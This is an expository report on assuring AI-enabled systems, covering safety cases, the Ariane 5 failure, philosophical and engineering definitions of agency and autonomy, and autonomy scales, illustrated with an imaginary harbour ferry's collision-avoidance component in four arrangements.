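# Agency of AI components and what it changes in assurance

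## AI components, AI-enabled systems and assurance cases

An AI component performs its function within a larger system using AI techniques, usually a model that has learned from data. Examples include software that detects pedestrians in a car's camera images and software that estimates which hospital patients are likely to deteriorate. An AI-enabled system is one in which at least one AI component plays an important part in the core function. For example, a car is an AI-enabled system if its braking depends on the pedestrian detector.

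Some AI components only inform a person. Others recommend an action, act unless a person stops them, or act alone. A component's agency is, roughly, how far it selects the action itself and how directly its selection takes effect. The evidence someone needs to decide whether to trust the whole system depends on the component's agency.

*Trustworthy and responsible AI*, the trade magazine *Operations Engineer*'s summary of guidance from the Norwegian assurance company DNV, defines an AI-enabled system more broadly as any system that contains or relies on an AI component. A ferry with a chatbot in its ticketing app would qualify under this definition but not under the narrower one, because the ferry does not need the chatbot to carry passengers.

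In *“State of the art” for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2024), a DNV study for Norway's offshore safety regulator, "system" covers the equipment, the people who operate it and the organisations that develop and maintain it.

### Safety belongs to the system

An engineer can measure a component's accuracy, strength or speed on a bench, but not its safety, because whether anyone gets hurt depends on what the component connects to and where people use it. DNV's *Safety assurance of complex systems Part 1* states that components do not possess the property "safety", which arises from the interactions between them. *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes the same view from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of safety engineering: "safety is a system property, not a component property".

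On the first flight of the European launcher Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, a component followed its specification and destroyed the system around it. The rocket carried two inertial reference units, which measure its attitude and movement. Their software was practically the same as on Ariane 4. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, describes a routine in that software that aligned the unit before lift-off and then kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, which Ariane 4 had needed but Ariane 5 did not.

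Ariane 5 also reached much higher horizontal speeds early in its flight. A value related to that speed grew too large for the software to convert to a 16-bit number. The software raised an error and the unit shut down, as its specification required. The backup unit, running the same software, had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The main computer then interpreted the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up.

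Nothing in the two units had broken, but nobody had tested them against the new Ariane 5 trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the units' specification, and the simulations of the complete flight used software stand-ins instead of the real units. ESA accepts in its summary, *Ariane 501* (1996), that the tests were not representative enough.

Information about a single component is still useful if it includes the conditions under which it holds. The board thought that if the specification had stated the unit's operating limits, the mismatch with the new trajectory would have become apparent.

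A system's safety depends on its surroundings as much as on its connections. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), an introductory guide from the UK's defence research laboratory, gives the example of a stationary vehicle, which may be safe in a parking space but probably not in the middle lane of a motorway. Engineers use the term "operating domain" for the conditions in which a system should work and its makers claim that it does.

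### Harm, hazard, risk and assurance

Safety engineers distinguish between harm, hazard, hazardous event and risk, terms that people often use interchangeably in ordinary speech. Harm is the bad outcome, such as a worker scalded by a steam boiler. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for the US Department of Defense, also counts damage to property, the environment, society and the mission as harm. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as steam under pressure in the boiler. A hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, such as the boiler bursting. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

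ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, defines risk more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. That definition suits a company's finances as well as the safety of its equipment, but the narrower definition is easier to work with for machinery that can injure people.

*Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (Hafver, 2025) defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so someone has to decide what is tolerable. British regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an owner stop once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Dstl points out that exposure also matters, since a few systems used briefly may need less assurance than thousands that run for years, even when each one is equally likely to fail.

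Assurance is justified confidence that a system will do what its owners intend without unacceptable risk. It is broader than a test, which Dstl defines as a check of one specific function against pass/fail criteria. Tests provide some of the grounds for this confidence, but for most real systems no number of tests can provide a guarantee. Dstl states explicitly that assurance does not guarantee trustworthiness or complete safety.

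*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses aircraft to explain why good test results aren't enough. An aircraft is fit to fly because engineering decisions throughout its development reduced the chance of harm. The absence of crashes in testing is part of the case, but it is not sufficient on its own. Dstl adds that assurers should also try to make the system misbehave, and that if they find no negative evidence at all, they probably haven't looked hard enough.

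### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case sets out the grounds for confidence so that someone else can check them. If it concerns safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and other fields, including aviation, the car industry and healthcare, have since adopted it.

The claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. Evidence is material such as a test result, a calculation or an inspection record. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) divides the argument into reasoning steps. Each step connects sub-claims to a higher claim, which holds if the sub-claims and the stated assumptions hold.

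People writing assurance cases tend to leave out the argument that links the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for placing evidence directly beneath the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. Without an argument between the two, a reader cannot see why those results should establish such a broad claim.

A pressure relief valve on the boiler is a small example, with invented figures. Suppose the pressure in the vessel must never exceed 11 bar.

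- **Claim:** the valve keeps the pressure in the vessel at or below 11 bar.
- **Sub-claim A:** the valve begins to open at 10 bar and is fully open by 11. *Evidence:* a calculation of the spring force, a bench test of this valve, and the records of its yearly retests.
- **Sub-claim B:** once fully open, the valve lets steam out faster than the boiler can make it. *Evidence:* a flow test in which the valve passed 2,400 kilograms of steam an hour at 11 bar, and a certificate that the boiler makes at most 2,000.
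- **Assumptions:** nobody has closed the pipe between the vessel and the valve, the outlet is clear, and the boiler burns the fuel for which the certificate holds.

The reasoning step is that if the valve is fully open by 11 bar, and steam then leaves faster than it arrives, the pressure cannot keep rising. The claim needs both sub-claims because the valve could open in time but be too small, or be large enough but stick.

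This case is strong because the requirement can be traced to a physical part. Steam at 10 bar pushes on a disc of 5 square centimetres with a force of 500 newtons, so a spring that holds the disc shut with 500 newtons gives way at 10 bar. An inspector can therefore check the requirement "open at 10 bar" by measuring the spring's force. If the valve opens late, she knows to examine the spring.

However, the valve's claim is about pressure, not safety. If the outlet discharges across a walkway, the steam can scald somebody even when everything in the valve's case is true. The case for the whole plant has to include the valve's claim, check its assumptions, and add a claim that the steam goes somewhere harmless.

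Adler and Klaes propose the same division of labour for machines with AI. The supplier argues that the component has a given property, the manufacturer that the machine is safe in its intended use, and the operating company that it is safe in its actual use. In one of their examples, an infrared camera that detects workers relies on the assumption that their body heat is detectable through clothing. No other component can make that assumption true, so it may become a rule about what people can wear.

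### What a learned component lacks

If a learned model replaces the spring, little remains in the middle of the structure. In traditional software, as Dstl describes it, engineers break a high-level requirement into increasingly detailed ones until each corresponds to something in the design. Developers of a learned component influence its behaviour only indirectly, by choosing the training data, the type of model and the loss function (the formula that scores errors during training). Much of the requirement exists only as examples in the training data, such as pictures of cats, and nobody has written out the complete rule. The finished model may consist of millions of numerical weights, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement as the spring corresponds to "open at 10 bar".

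If a valve fails a test, an engineer can adjust the spring, but Dstl notes that it can be difficult to know how to change a learned algorithm. Passing a test is also weaker evidence for a learned model. If a valve holds at 9 bar and opens at 10, the engineer can use physics to predict what it will do at 9.5. Kapusta and colleagues warn that small changes in a learned model's input may produce chaotic changes in its output, that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee its behaviour, and that testers cannot try every condition.

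Adler and Klaes quantified the gap between safety requirements and the error rates of learned models in 2022. The strictest level in industrial functional safety allows a safety function to fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. Learned models for common classification tasks made an error between once in 10 and once in 1,000, even after developers had applied many of the usual precautions. These error rates depend heavily on the task and are now several years old. The more lasting difficulty is that developers have to measure a model's error rate because they can't derive it from the design, the way they can derive a valve's opening pressure from its spring.

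The Ariane 5 failure shows that this contrast should not be overstated. The software was conventional and had a specification, but the specification was wrong for the flight. Traceability did let the investigators diagnose the failure quickly and exactly. The board started work on 13 June and, by the time it reported on 19 July, had traced the failure to one unprotected number conversion, which engineers could then correct. When a learned model errs on a particular input, there is usually no single line of code to correct.

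None of this rules out an assurance case for an AI-enabled system. DNV (2026) argues that established methods from safety-critical industries are still a sound starting point, as long as engineers update the evidence when models, data or operating conditions change. But the case has to rely more on measured performance and on the rest of the system.

### One model in four arrangements

The example from here on is an imaginary small passenger ferry that crosses a busy harbour with one officer on the bridge. Its collision-avoidance component takes in radar and camera data, works out where nearby vessels are and how they are moving, and calculates a course that keeps clear of them. The ferry company can install it in four arrangements:

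1. **It displays nearby vessels.** The officer sees them on a screen, then decides on a course and steers. The component's calculated course goes nowhere.
2. **It recommends a course.** The screen also shows the calculated course, and nothing happens until the officer acts on it.
3. **It changes course unless the officer vetoes.** The component announces the new course, and the ferry turns if the officer does nothing.
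4. **It changes course alone.** The calculated course goes straight to the steering, and the officer has no part in the decision.

The model is the same in all four, with the same weights, training data and test results. Only the connections and the officer's job differ. A laboratory that examined the model without knowing how the company meant to install it would report the same findings for all four.

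Markussen and colleagues hold that such a report is not enough, and that engineers must qualify an AI model against the requirements for the whole system, with more effort for more critical systems. They also distinguish advisory systems, which support a person's decision, from control systems, which regulate the process themselves. They expect the petroleum industry to use AI mainly for advice before using it for control. On the ferry, the display and the recommendation are advisory, while the other two arrangements are control. They consider advice a risk too, since wrong information can lead an operator to make a wrong decision and so cause an accident.

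Suppose the model misses a kayak in the glare of a low sun. If the component only displays nearby vessels, the officer is steering and has reason to look out of the window, so she may well see the kayak herself. If the component changes course on its own, the ferry keeps heading towards the kayak unless something else on board intervenes. The model makes the same mistake in both cases, and the difference does not appear in its test report. What must the ferry's builder show in the second case that the builder need not show in the first?

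## What it means for an AI component to have agency

The ferry's model is the same in all four arrangements, so anything extra that the builder must show must come from how the company connects and uses it. DNV's recommended practice *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (DNV-RP-0671, 2023) makes this distinction by attributing a component's effect on the rest of the system, and on the people around it, partly to the component's characteristics and partly to its agency.

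DNV distributes the full text to registered users of its online platform. The wording here follows the summary in *Operations Engineer*. Characteristics include accuracy, robustness, how well people can interpret the component and explain decisions made with it, and properties that bear on bias, privacy or security. For agency the summary gives three aspects instead of a one-sentence definition:

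- **Interaction:** how people and the surrounding system interact with the component and use it.
- **Authority:** the component's authority in relation to people and to other components.
- **Autonomy:** how far it directs itself and can decide or act "solely based on its perceptions without human supervision and control".

An AI component's agency increases with its authority and autonomy and decreases with human oversight. More agency may lower the overall risk when the component does a task better or faster than a person, so DNV doesn't equate agency with danger.

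A slide from DNV (2024) is consistent with this. It sorts the risks of AI into data, algorithms and systems with AI. "AI Agency" appears to fall in the last group, next to the human in the loop, while bias falls under data and explainability under algorithms.

The three aspects overlap a good deal. A component that acts without supervision usually has authority to do so, and both facts also describe how people use it. The working definition from the first section, based on selection and direct effect, includes most of what the three aspects describe. Philosophers and computer scientists have mostly meant something stricter by agency, but it would be impractical for a safety engineer to have to settle their disputes before assessing a ferry.

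### Five cases for the stricter definitions

Five cases help to compare the definitions. The first is an ordinary thermostat. The second is an image classifier that labels hospital scans "clear" or "suspicious" and stores the labels in a file that nobody uses. The third is the same classifier, with the same weights, after the hospital connects it to the booking system so that "clear" cancels the patient's follow-up appointment. The fourth is a cooling-plant controller that has finished training by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. The fifth is a language-model agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. It reads a clinic's email and rearranges appointments over several steps.

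**Intentional action.** Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for the person's reason. Donald Davidson added in 1963 that the reason, a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it, must cause the action. He later argued that a person is the agent of whatever she does if it can be described in a way that makes it intentional. Someone who tips out a cup of coffee thinking it is tea is therefore the agent of spilling the coffee, even though she only meant to spill tea.

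We can explain why a thermostat switched the heating on by describing temperatures and switches, without citing any reason of the thermostat's own. The same is true of the classifiers and the controller. The language-model agent is a harder case because it will produce a fluent reason for moving an appointment. For Davidson, giving a reason wouldn't be enough, because that reason may have had nothing to do with what caused the choice. Philosophers also disagree about whether such a system has beliefs or desires at all.

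**Minimal agency.** In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) drop the requirement that an agent have a mind and set three others. An agent must define its own boundary as an individual, be the source of its activity (which they call interactional asymmetry), and regulate that activity by norms. Their full definition adds that the activity helps keep the agent in existence. A very simple cell can qualify as an agent.

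On Barandiaran and colleagues' account, none of the five artefacts is an agent, because all of them fail the first condition, that a system must supply its own identity. A desk, a lamp and some papers make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues think that people usually call robots agents on similar grounds: the parts move as one body and the whole meets a standard that a designer finds useful. They argue that if an observer has to supply the identity, something must supply the observer's identity too, which leads to an infinite regress. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025), a more recent statement of the view, describes agents as systems in which norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria.

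**The intentional stance.** Daniel Dennett's account of agency depends on how an observer predicts a system. The observer can predict it from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational holder of beliefs and desires. Dennett calls the third method the intentional stance. Roughly, a system counts as an agent if this method is useful for predicting it.

It matters whether the stance is useful because, as *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out, any system with outputs fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets 20 degrees can have the goal of setting 20 degrees, and a rock can have the goal of rolling downhill. Attributing desires to a working thermostat predicts little that the wiring diagram doesn't, and much the same is true of both classifiers. But an observer can often predict the controller's next adjustment more easily from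 the reward than from thousands of weights. The stance is more useful still for the language-model agent, where "It is looking for a free slot on Thursday" may be the only practical way to predict what it does next.

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed three criteria for agency: interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. An agent is interactive because it responds to a stimulus by changing state, autonomous because it can also change state without a stimulus, and adaptable because it can change the rules by which it changes state. An observer judges whether a system meets these criteria at a chosen "level of abstraction", meaning a particular set of observable features.

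The thermostat changes state only when something outside it changes, so it isn't autonomous in this sense. Neither classifier does anything until an image arrives, and their weights stay fixed. The controller could be adaptable only during training. The language-model agent keeps working between messages, and the notes it saves can change how it responds later, so it meets the criteria for an observer who sees only its behaviour. An observer who also sees the fixed weights and the stored notes may conclude that the rules never changed.

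Floridi and Sanders wanted to show that software could be a moral agent. *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, a chapter on their work, criticises both that aim and their use of the three criteria. An engineer can assess the booking system without deciding whether software can be a moral agent.

**The causal test.** *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they choose actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. Its simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Because of some ice, the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose, and otherwise ends up on the other side. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability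 0.3.

If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, and gives the mouse a chance to learn this, the two figures swap and the mouse starts going left. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not change when the pipe gets wider.

The formal version distinguishes ordinary variables, such as the mouse's direction and position, from "mechanisms", which fix how each variable depends on its causes. The mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese are all mechanisms. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks which others respond. The mouse's decision rule responds when the usual place of the cheese changes, so the mouse's direction counts as a decision, and getting the cheese is the decision's objective.

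Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. A thermostat alone does not qualify, because if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it keeps switching the device on in a cold room and makes the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, they count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy.

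The same applies to the classifiers, which would still output the same labels if the hospital reversed the connection so that "clear" booked an appointment instead of cancelling one. The language-model agent could plausibly adapt if someone told it, as they would tell a person, that the cancel command now deletes the patient's record. This would be a new policy if the analyst counts the text given to the model as part of the policy, and otherwise the old policy with a new input.

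Many of the verdicts in the table, including all those on the classifiers, come from applying a definition to a case that the definition's proponents did not discuss.

| Sense of agency | Thermostat | Classifier, label unused | Classifier, label cancels | Trained controller | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional action | No | No | No | No | Disputed |
| Minimal agency | No | No | No | No | No |
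| Intentional stance | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly | Often | Yes |
| Interactivity, autonomy, adaptability | No | No | No | At most while learning | Yes, judged by behaviour alone |
| Causal test | Only with its designers | Only with its training | Only with its training | Only with its training | Arguably, if told of the change |
| Assurance | Little choice, direct effect | Little choice, no effect | Little choice, direct effect | Wider choice, direct effect | Wide choice, effect depends on its permissions |

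### Why the two classifiers differ

The two classifiers get the same verdict in every row except the last. This is expected because the five stricter definitions are mostly about a system's internal workings or how it came about, and the two classifiers are identical inside.

Agency in the assurance sense belongs to a component in an arrangement, not to a model. Suppose a hospital uses two copies of a model with identical weights. A wrong "clear" from the first copy sits in a file, while a wrong "clear" from the second cancels the follow-up appointment at which a doctor might have found the tumour. If agency belonged to the model, both copies would have the same amount of it, and the term would not capture the difference that the hospital most needs to know about. Builders use "load-bearing" in this way, since two walls of the same brick differ if a floor rests on only one of them.

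A supplier therefore can't state a classifier's agency on its data sheet, although it can list the uses it has tested. A hospital can also raise a component's agency without changing the model, for example by changing a setting in the booking system so that it cancels appointments based on the classifier's label. Rerunning the model's tests would not reveal this change, so whoever maintains the assurance case has to track connections as well as software versions. Hafver describes DNV's process as setting requirements for AI components "and their use", which fits this reading.

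How a model is deployed determines how much of its ability is used, but deployment can't add abilities the model lacks. For example, a classifier with two possible labels can't write to a patient, whatever the hospital connects it to.

### Latitude and directness

The working definition of agency has two parts, latitude and directness, and a component can have much of one and little of the other. Latitude is how much the component selects, meaning how many outcomes are open to it and how little its instructions settle in advance. Directness is how little stands between the selection and its effect, whether people, checks, delays or other software.

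A language model that drafts a hospital's evacuation plan has a lot of latitude and very little directness. It selects routes, priorities and staffing from an enormous number of possibilities, but nothing happens until a committee has reviewed, revised and approved the draft. At the other extreme is a camera model that stops a table saw's blade when it detects a hand. It can only stop the blade or leave it running, but if it misses the hand, nobody has time to correct it.

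Assessing agency requires both latitude and directness. An assessor who looked only at latitude would put the saw close to the thermostat and might not examine it very hard. One who looked only at directness would put the evacuation plan close to the unused label, even though a committee can easily overlook a bad assumption on page 30. The two parts seem to multiply rather than add, since a component that can produce only one output, or whose output is never used, has no agency however high the other part is. This is only a rough guide, because neither part has an agreed scale.

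The ferry's four arrangements differ almost entirely in directness. In all four, the component calculates a course from the same range of options, and the only difference is what happens to that course afterwards.

A human veto does not stop an AI component from being an agent in the causal sense. Kenton and colleagues model a system whose decisions a human can override. Under the causal test, its choices still count as decisions that serve its own objective, though the override makes their effect less direct. They also find that such a system will generally do worse by its objective if it ignores information about how the overriding works. This suggests that if a component learned with the override in place, its choices may already reflect how people tend to step in.

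Latitude also depends on the arrangement, which is easier to miss because latitude looks like a property of the model. An experiment in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gives some idea of how much instructions can matter. The model GLM-5.2 analysed the same medical evidence under three sets of instructions, all of which presented the exposure under study as a vaccine. With neutral instructions, it reached an affirmative conclusion 12% of the time. The rate rose to 28% when the prompt specified the quantity to estimate, which was the total causal effect of the exposure on disease incidence. It reached 46% when the prompt also explained that follow-up visits and medication use came after the exposure, a strong hint to leave them out of the analysis.

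So the rate nearly quadrupled with no change to the model or the evidence. These results cover one model on one kind of task, and the extra text only nudged the model towards an analysis without ruling out the others. To reduce latitude reliably, a hospital would have to remove options, for instance by fixing the analysis in code. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) takes a view of agents that suits this kind of engineering. It characterises an agent's autonomy by the factors that restrict what can be "up to" the agent, whereas debates about free will usually concentrate on how an agent is free.

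### Can a component have agency by itself?

One objection is that agency belongs only to whole systems. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to drive itself as a whole, and exclude a system that an isolated internal module sets in motion. If they are right, a component cannot have agency. The ferry needs an officer, an engine, a company and a model to cross the harbour, so picking out the model as the agent looks arbitrary.

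Abel and colleagues take the objection further. They start from four conditions for agency: having a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, having a goal, and adapting to pursue it. They argue that whoever judges whether a system meets each condition must first make a choice. The boundary of a person with a stick may or may not include the stick, and the boundary of a learning system may include its whole neural network and its random number generator or only the last few layers. The judge also has to choose the variables in the causal model, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Abel and colleagues call these choices a reference frame and conclude that any measurement of agency is relative to one. *Situated Agency* (McGann, 2014) had already raised the possibility that agency is something people ascribe to systems and not an essential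 feature of them.

The causal test gives this some support. Kenton and colleagues accept that whether a variable counts as a decision depends on which other variables are in the model. One of their examples is a learning system in which an "actor" selects actions using reward estimates from a "critic". They first describe the system accurately as two agents, then in less detail as one.

Agency seems to be relative to a frame, but the concept can still be useful, just as speed limits are useful even though speed is relative to a frame too. Abel and colleagues argue for this philosophically, without a formal proof, and leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. Assurance has a fairly good principle, because the assessor's purpose fixes most of the frame. The claim in the assurance case specifies the system, and the assessor can draw the component's boundary where someone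 could test, replace or disconnect it. For the classifier, the input is a scan and the output is a label. The assessor can then ask what would happen if the label were different and everything else stayed the same, and get a definite answer.

Two assessors might still set the component's boundary differently. One might include the rule that turns "clear" into a cancellation, so her component cancels appointments, while the other treats that rule as part of a second component, so his produces labels. They should agree about the hospital as a whole, but because they divide it differently, each has to state the boundary along with the verdict.

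The objection about whole systems is also partly right. Suppose a model sorts patients by risk to inform doctors, and a year later somebody adds software that cancels appointments for everyone in the lowest-risk group. Reviewed separately, the model looks advisory and the software looks like simple bookkeeping, but together they determine who sees a doctor. An assessor who rates components one at a time can miss this, so the assessor has to trace each output through to its effect on a patient.

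### Does the word hide the people who delegated?

Another objection is that the word "agency" can obscure human responsibility. "The AI cancelled the appointment" describes the AI as if it were a clerk, and leaves out the manager who connected the labels to the booking system and the supplier who set the threshold between "clear" and "suspicious". If a patient's tumour then goes unnoticed, this wording can make it easier for both of them to avoid blame. The worry has a history in computer ethics. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, discusses whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its original designer is no longer responsible for its behaviour.

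In the assurance sense, agency does not imply belief, intention or blame, and even a thermostat has a little of it. Agency is relational and depends on people's decisions, since a component can have a direct effect only when somebody connects it to something and permits it to act. A finding of high agency therefore gives an assessor a reason to ask who did that and on what grounds, but it does not settle who is responsible for a harmful action, such as a cancellation.

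The objection is still right about how readers outside the field will understand the word "agency", and a definition in a safety document probably won't change that. Other words have problems too, since a display can have a strong "influence" on an officer without selecting anything, and "authority" covers what a component may do but not how much it selects. A better remedy is to state the delegation in the claim, with a person or an organisation as the subject: "The hospital allows the classifier's label to cancel follow-up appointments without review, and the head of radiology approved this in March."

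## Autonomy, automation and how their degrees are described

DNV counts autonomy as one aspect of agency, but people who build and assess machines use "autonomy" in several incompatible ways. They use "automation" more consistently, to mean that a machine performs a task using responses that somebody specified in advance, as a lift does when it stops at the floor a passenger has chosen.

Dstl defines autonomy as the characteristic of a system that uses AI to determine its own course of action by making its own decisions. Unlike a "highly-automated" system, an autonomous one can respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. Dstl points out that this ability makes autonomous systems both valuable and hard to assure.

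*INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025), a University of York framework for classifying AI systems, defines autonomy as a system's capacity to accomplish its objectives independently of human operational control. Porter and colleagues stipulate this definition because they think engineers still largely lack a shared one. It does not mention AI or unforeseen situations.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) defines an agent as autonomous if no "principal", meaning a person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, retains authority over its behaviour. If somebody has authorised the agent to act for them and can revoke that authorisation, the agent is "delegated", however well it operates without help. An agent with an owner can still be autonomous, because the owner may be able to shut it down without having this kind of authority over what it does. Ferreira's account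 is purely theoretical.

The three definitions differ on fairly ordinary machines, such as a fire sprinkler whose glass bulb bursts at a certain temperature, a robotaxi whose passenger sets the destination, and a chess program that trains by playing against itself.

| System | Dstl | Porter and colleagues | Ferreira |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire sprinkler | Automated, not autonomous | Autonomous | Not an agent at all |
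| Robotaxi | Autonomous | Autonomous, except when it needs remote help | Delegated |
| Chess program in self-play | Autonomous within the rules of chess | Autonomous | Autonomous |

Most of these verdicts come from applying the definitions to new cases. The sprinkler puts out fires without anyone's help, which is all the York definition requires, but it has only one response and no AI. Ferreira discusses a thermostat, which is not an agent because its threshold is fixed and it doesn't appraise the situation. The same seems true of the sprinkler.

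Ferreira discusses a vehicle whose owner sets the destination and can override the trip, and classes it as delegated. A robotaxi whose passenger has the same powers belongs in the same category. Ferreira also gives a self-play game agent as an example of autonomy. But a self-play chess program becomes delegated, with no change to its code, if a player enters it in a tournament on her behalf and can withdraw it.

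The sprinkler also shows that a system can be both automated and autonomous, because its response is entirely laid down in advance and it needs nobody to operate it. For the robotaxi, an assessor needs to know all three things in the definitions: how it behaves in situations its developers didn't foresee, whether anyone has to help it drive, and who can stop it. From here on, this report uses "autonomy" in the York sense, because most scales of autonomy measure how much a person still has to do.

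Sources differ on what to measure. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) treats autonomy as the complexity of the tasks that an agent can reliably handle without human help. In the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent has low autonomy if it frequently pauses for approval. A very capable agent that has to ask before every step would therefore rate high on the first measure and low on the second.

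### Ten levels for submarines and six for cars

Porter and colleagues trace the practice of ranking machines by level to factories in the 1950s. The best-known early scale has ten levels, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed in 1978 for the remote control of underwater vehicles.

In the version that people usually cite, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 the computer acts by itself. It always informs the person at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

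Three of the ferry's arrangements fit this scale quite well. Recommending a course is level 4, changing course unless the officer vetoes it is level 6, and changing course alone is level 7 if the component informs the officer afterwards. The display fits badly because it doesn't suggest anything, which puts it at level 1 with a ship that has no computer, even though the officer may be steering by what the component detects.

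The car industry's scale comes from SAE International, an engineering society. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises its six levels. At level 0 the driver does everything. A level 1 car has one automated driving aid, and a level 2 car combines several while the driver stays engaged. At level 3 the car handles all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. At level 4 it needs no driver under specified conditions, and at level 5 it never needs one.

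On this scale, the driver has less and less to do up to level 4, but the step from 4 to 5 only widens the conditions in which the car can drive. A shuttle on a fenced private road and a taxi in a city centre can both be level 4, although the taxi's builder needs far more evidence that the vehicle is safe.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites the SAE levels to show that a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. For AI agents, it adopts five levels named after the user's role, from an operator who directs every action to an observer who can only monitor.

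### Separating the decision from the information

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed rating a machine separately on four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. As Porter and colleagues explain, the aim was to help designers choose a suitable level of automation for each function. The ferry's four arrangements look like this:

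| Arrangement | Acquire | Analyse | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displays nearby vessels | Component | Component | Officer | Officer |
| Recommends a course | Component | Component | Component proposes, officer chooses | Officer |
| Changes course unless vetoed | Component | Component | Component, subject to veto | Component |
| Changes course alone | Component | Component | Component | Component |

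The officer can still look out of the window, so she has some share in the first two functions as long as she has a part in the decision. The table still corrects the display's rating on the ten-level scale, because it shows that the component does much of the work before anyone decides anything.

Porter and colleagues object that a family of four-function schemes describes the machine but leaves out the complexity of its mission and surroundings. The table, for example, would look the same if the ferry crossed an empty lake.

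### INSYTE's eight dimensions

INSYTE also covers the system's surroundings, what the system does and how its developers specified it. Porter and colleagues drew on 25 projects in fields such as healthcare, shipping, mining and space to define eight dimensions in four groups, each dimension with levels from 0 to 5. A free worksheet on the University of York's *INSYTE* web page lets users choose a level for each dimension, prompts them for a reason and plots the result on a radar chart.

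The last two columns score the ferry when the component recommends a course and when it changes course alone.

| Group | Dimension | Level 0 | Level 5 | Recommends | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Underspecification | Engineers have encoded every requirement as a rule | Requirements are mostly high-level objectives | 3 | 3 |
| System design | Adaptiveness | Works only without uncertainty or change | Adapts ahead of foreseen changes, reacts to unforeseen ones and learns | 2 | 2 |
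| Functionality | Breadth | One type of task | Many types of task, with variants | 1 | 1 |
| Functionality | Depth | One routine step | Many very complex steps | 2 | 2 |
| Environment | Diversity | Nothing else is present | Unlimited kinds of things and interactions | 4 | 4 |
| Environment | Dynamism | Almost nothing changes | Change is high in at least two of frequency, speed and size | 4 | 4 |
| Independence | From intervention | A person must intervene continuously | Nobody ever has to intervene | 2 | 5 |
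| Independence | From oversight | A person monitors continuously | People review only accidents and incidents | 0 | 4 |

The scores rest on assumptions about the imaginary ferry. Its developers trained the model mostly on labelled examples, which gives level 3 for underspecification. It handles several known kinds of change using tactics the developers chose beforehand (2). It performs variants of one task (1), which involves a few complex steps (2). The harbour contains many kinds of vessels that interact constantly (4), and conditions there change often, though at moderate speed (4).

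In the table of levels for independence from intervention, a system that only informs a person's decision is at level 1 and one that directs it is at level 2, so the recommending ferry gets 2. In the manuscript's text, the same two cases are at levels 2 and 3, so even a careful user could be off by one level. On oversight, the recommending ferry gets 0 because the officer sees every recommendation before anything happens. The ferry that steers alone gets 4, assuming the company regularly audits its logs but nobody watches each crossing.

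Six of the eight scores are the same in both arrangements, as one would expect, because the model and the harbour haven't changed.

Porter and colleagues treat intervention and oversight separately because a system may rarely need help but still need frequent monitoring, for instance to comply with the law. Suppose the harbour authority requires an officer to watch the self-steering ferry throughout, although she never has to touch the wheel. The ferry then scores 5 for independence from intervention and 0 for independence from oversight. On a scale that merges the two, it could be rated as fully autonomous or as closely supervised, but not as both.

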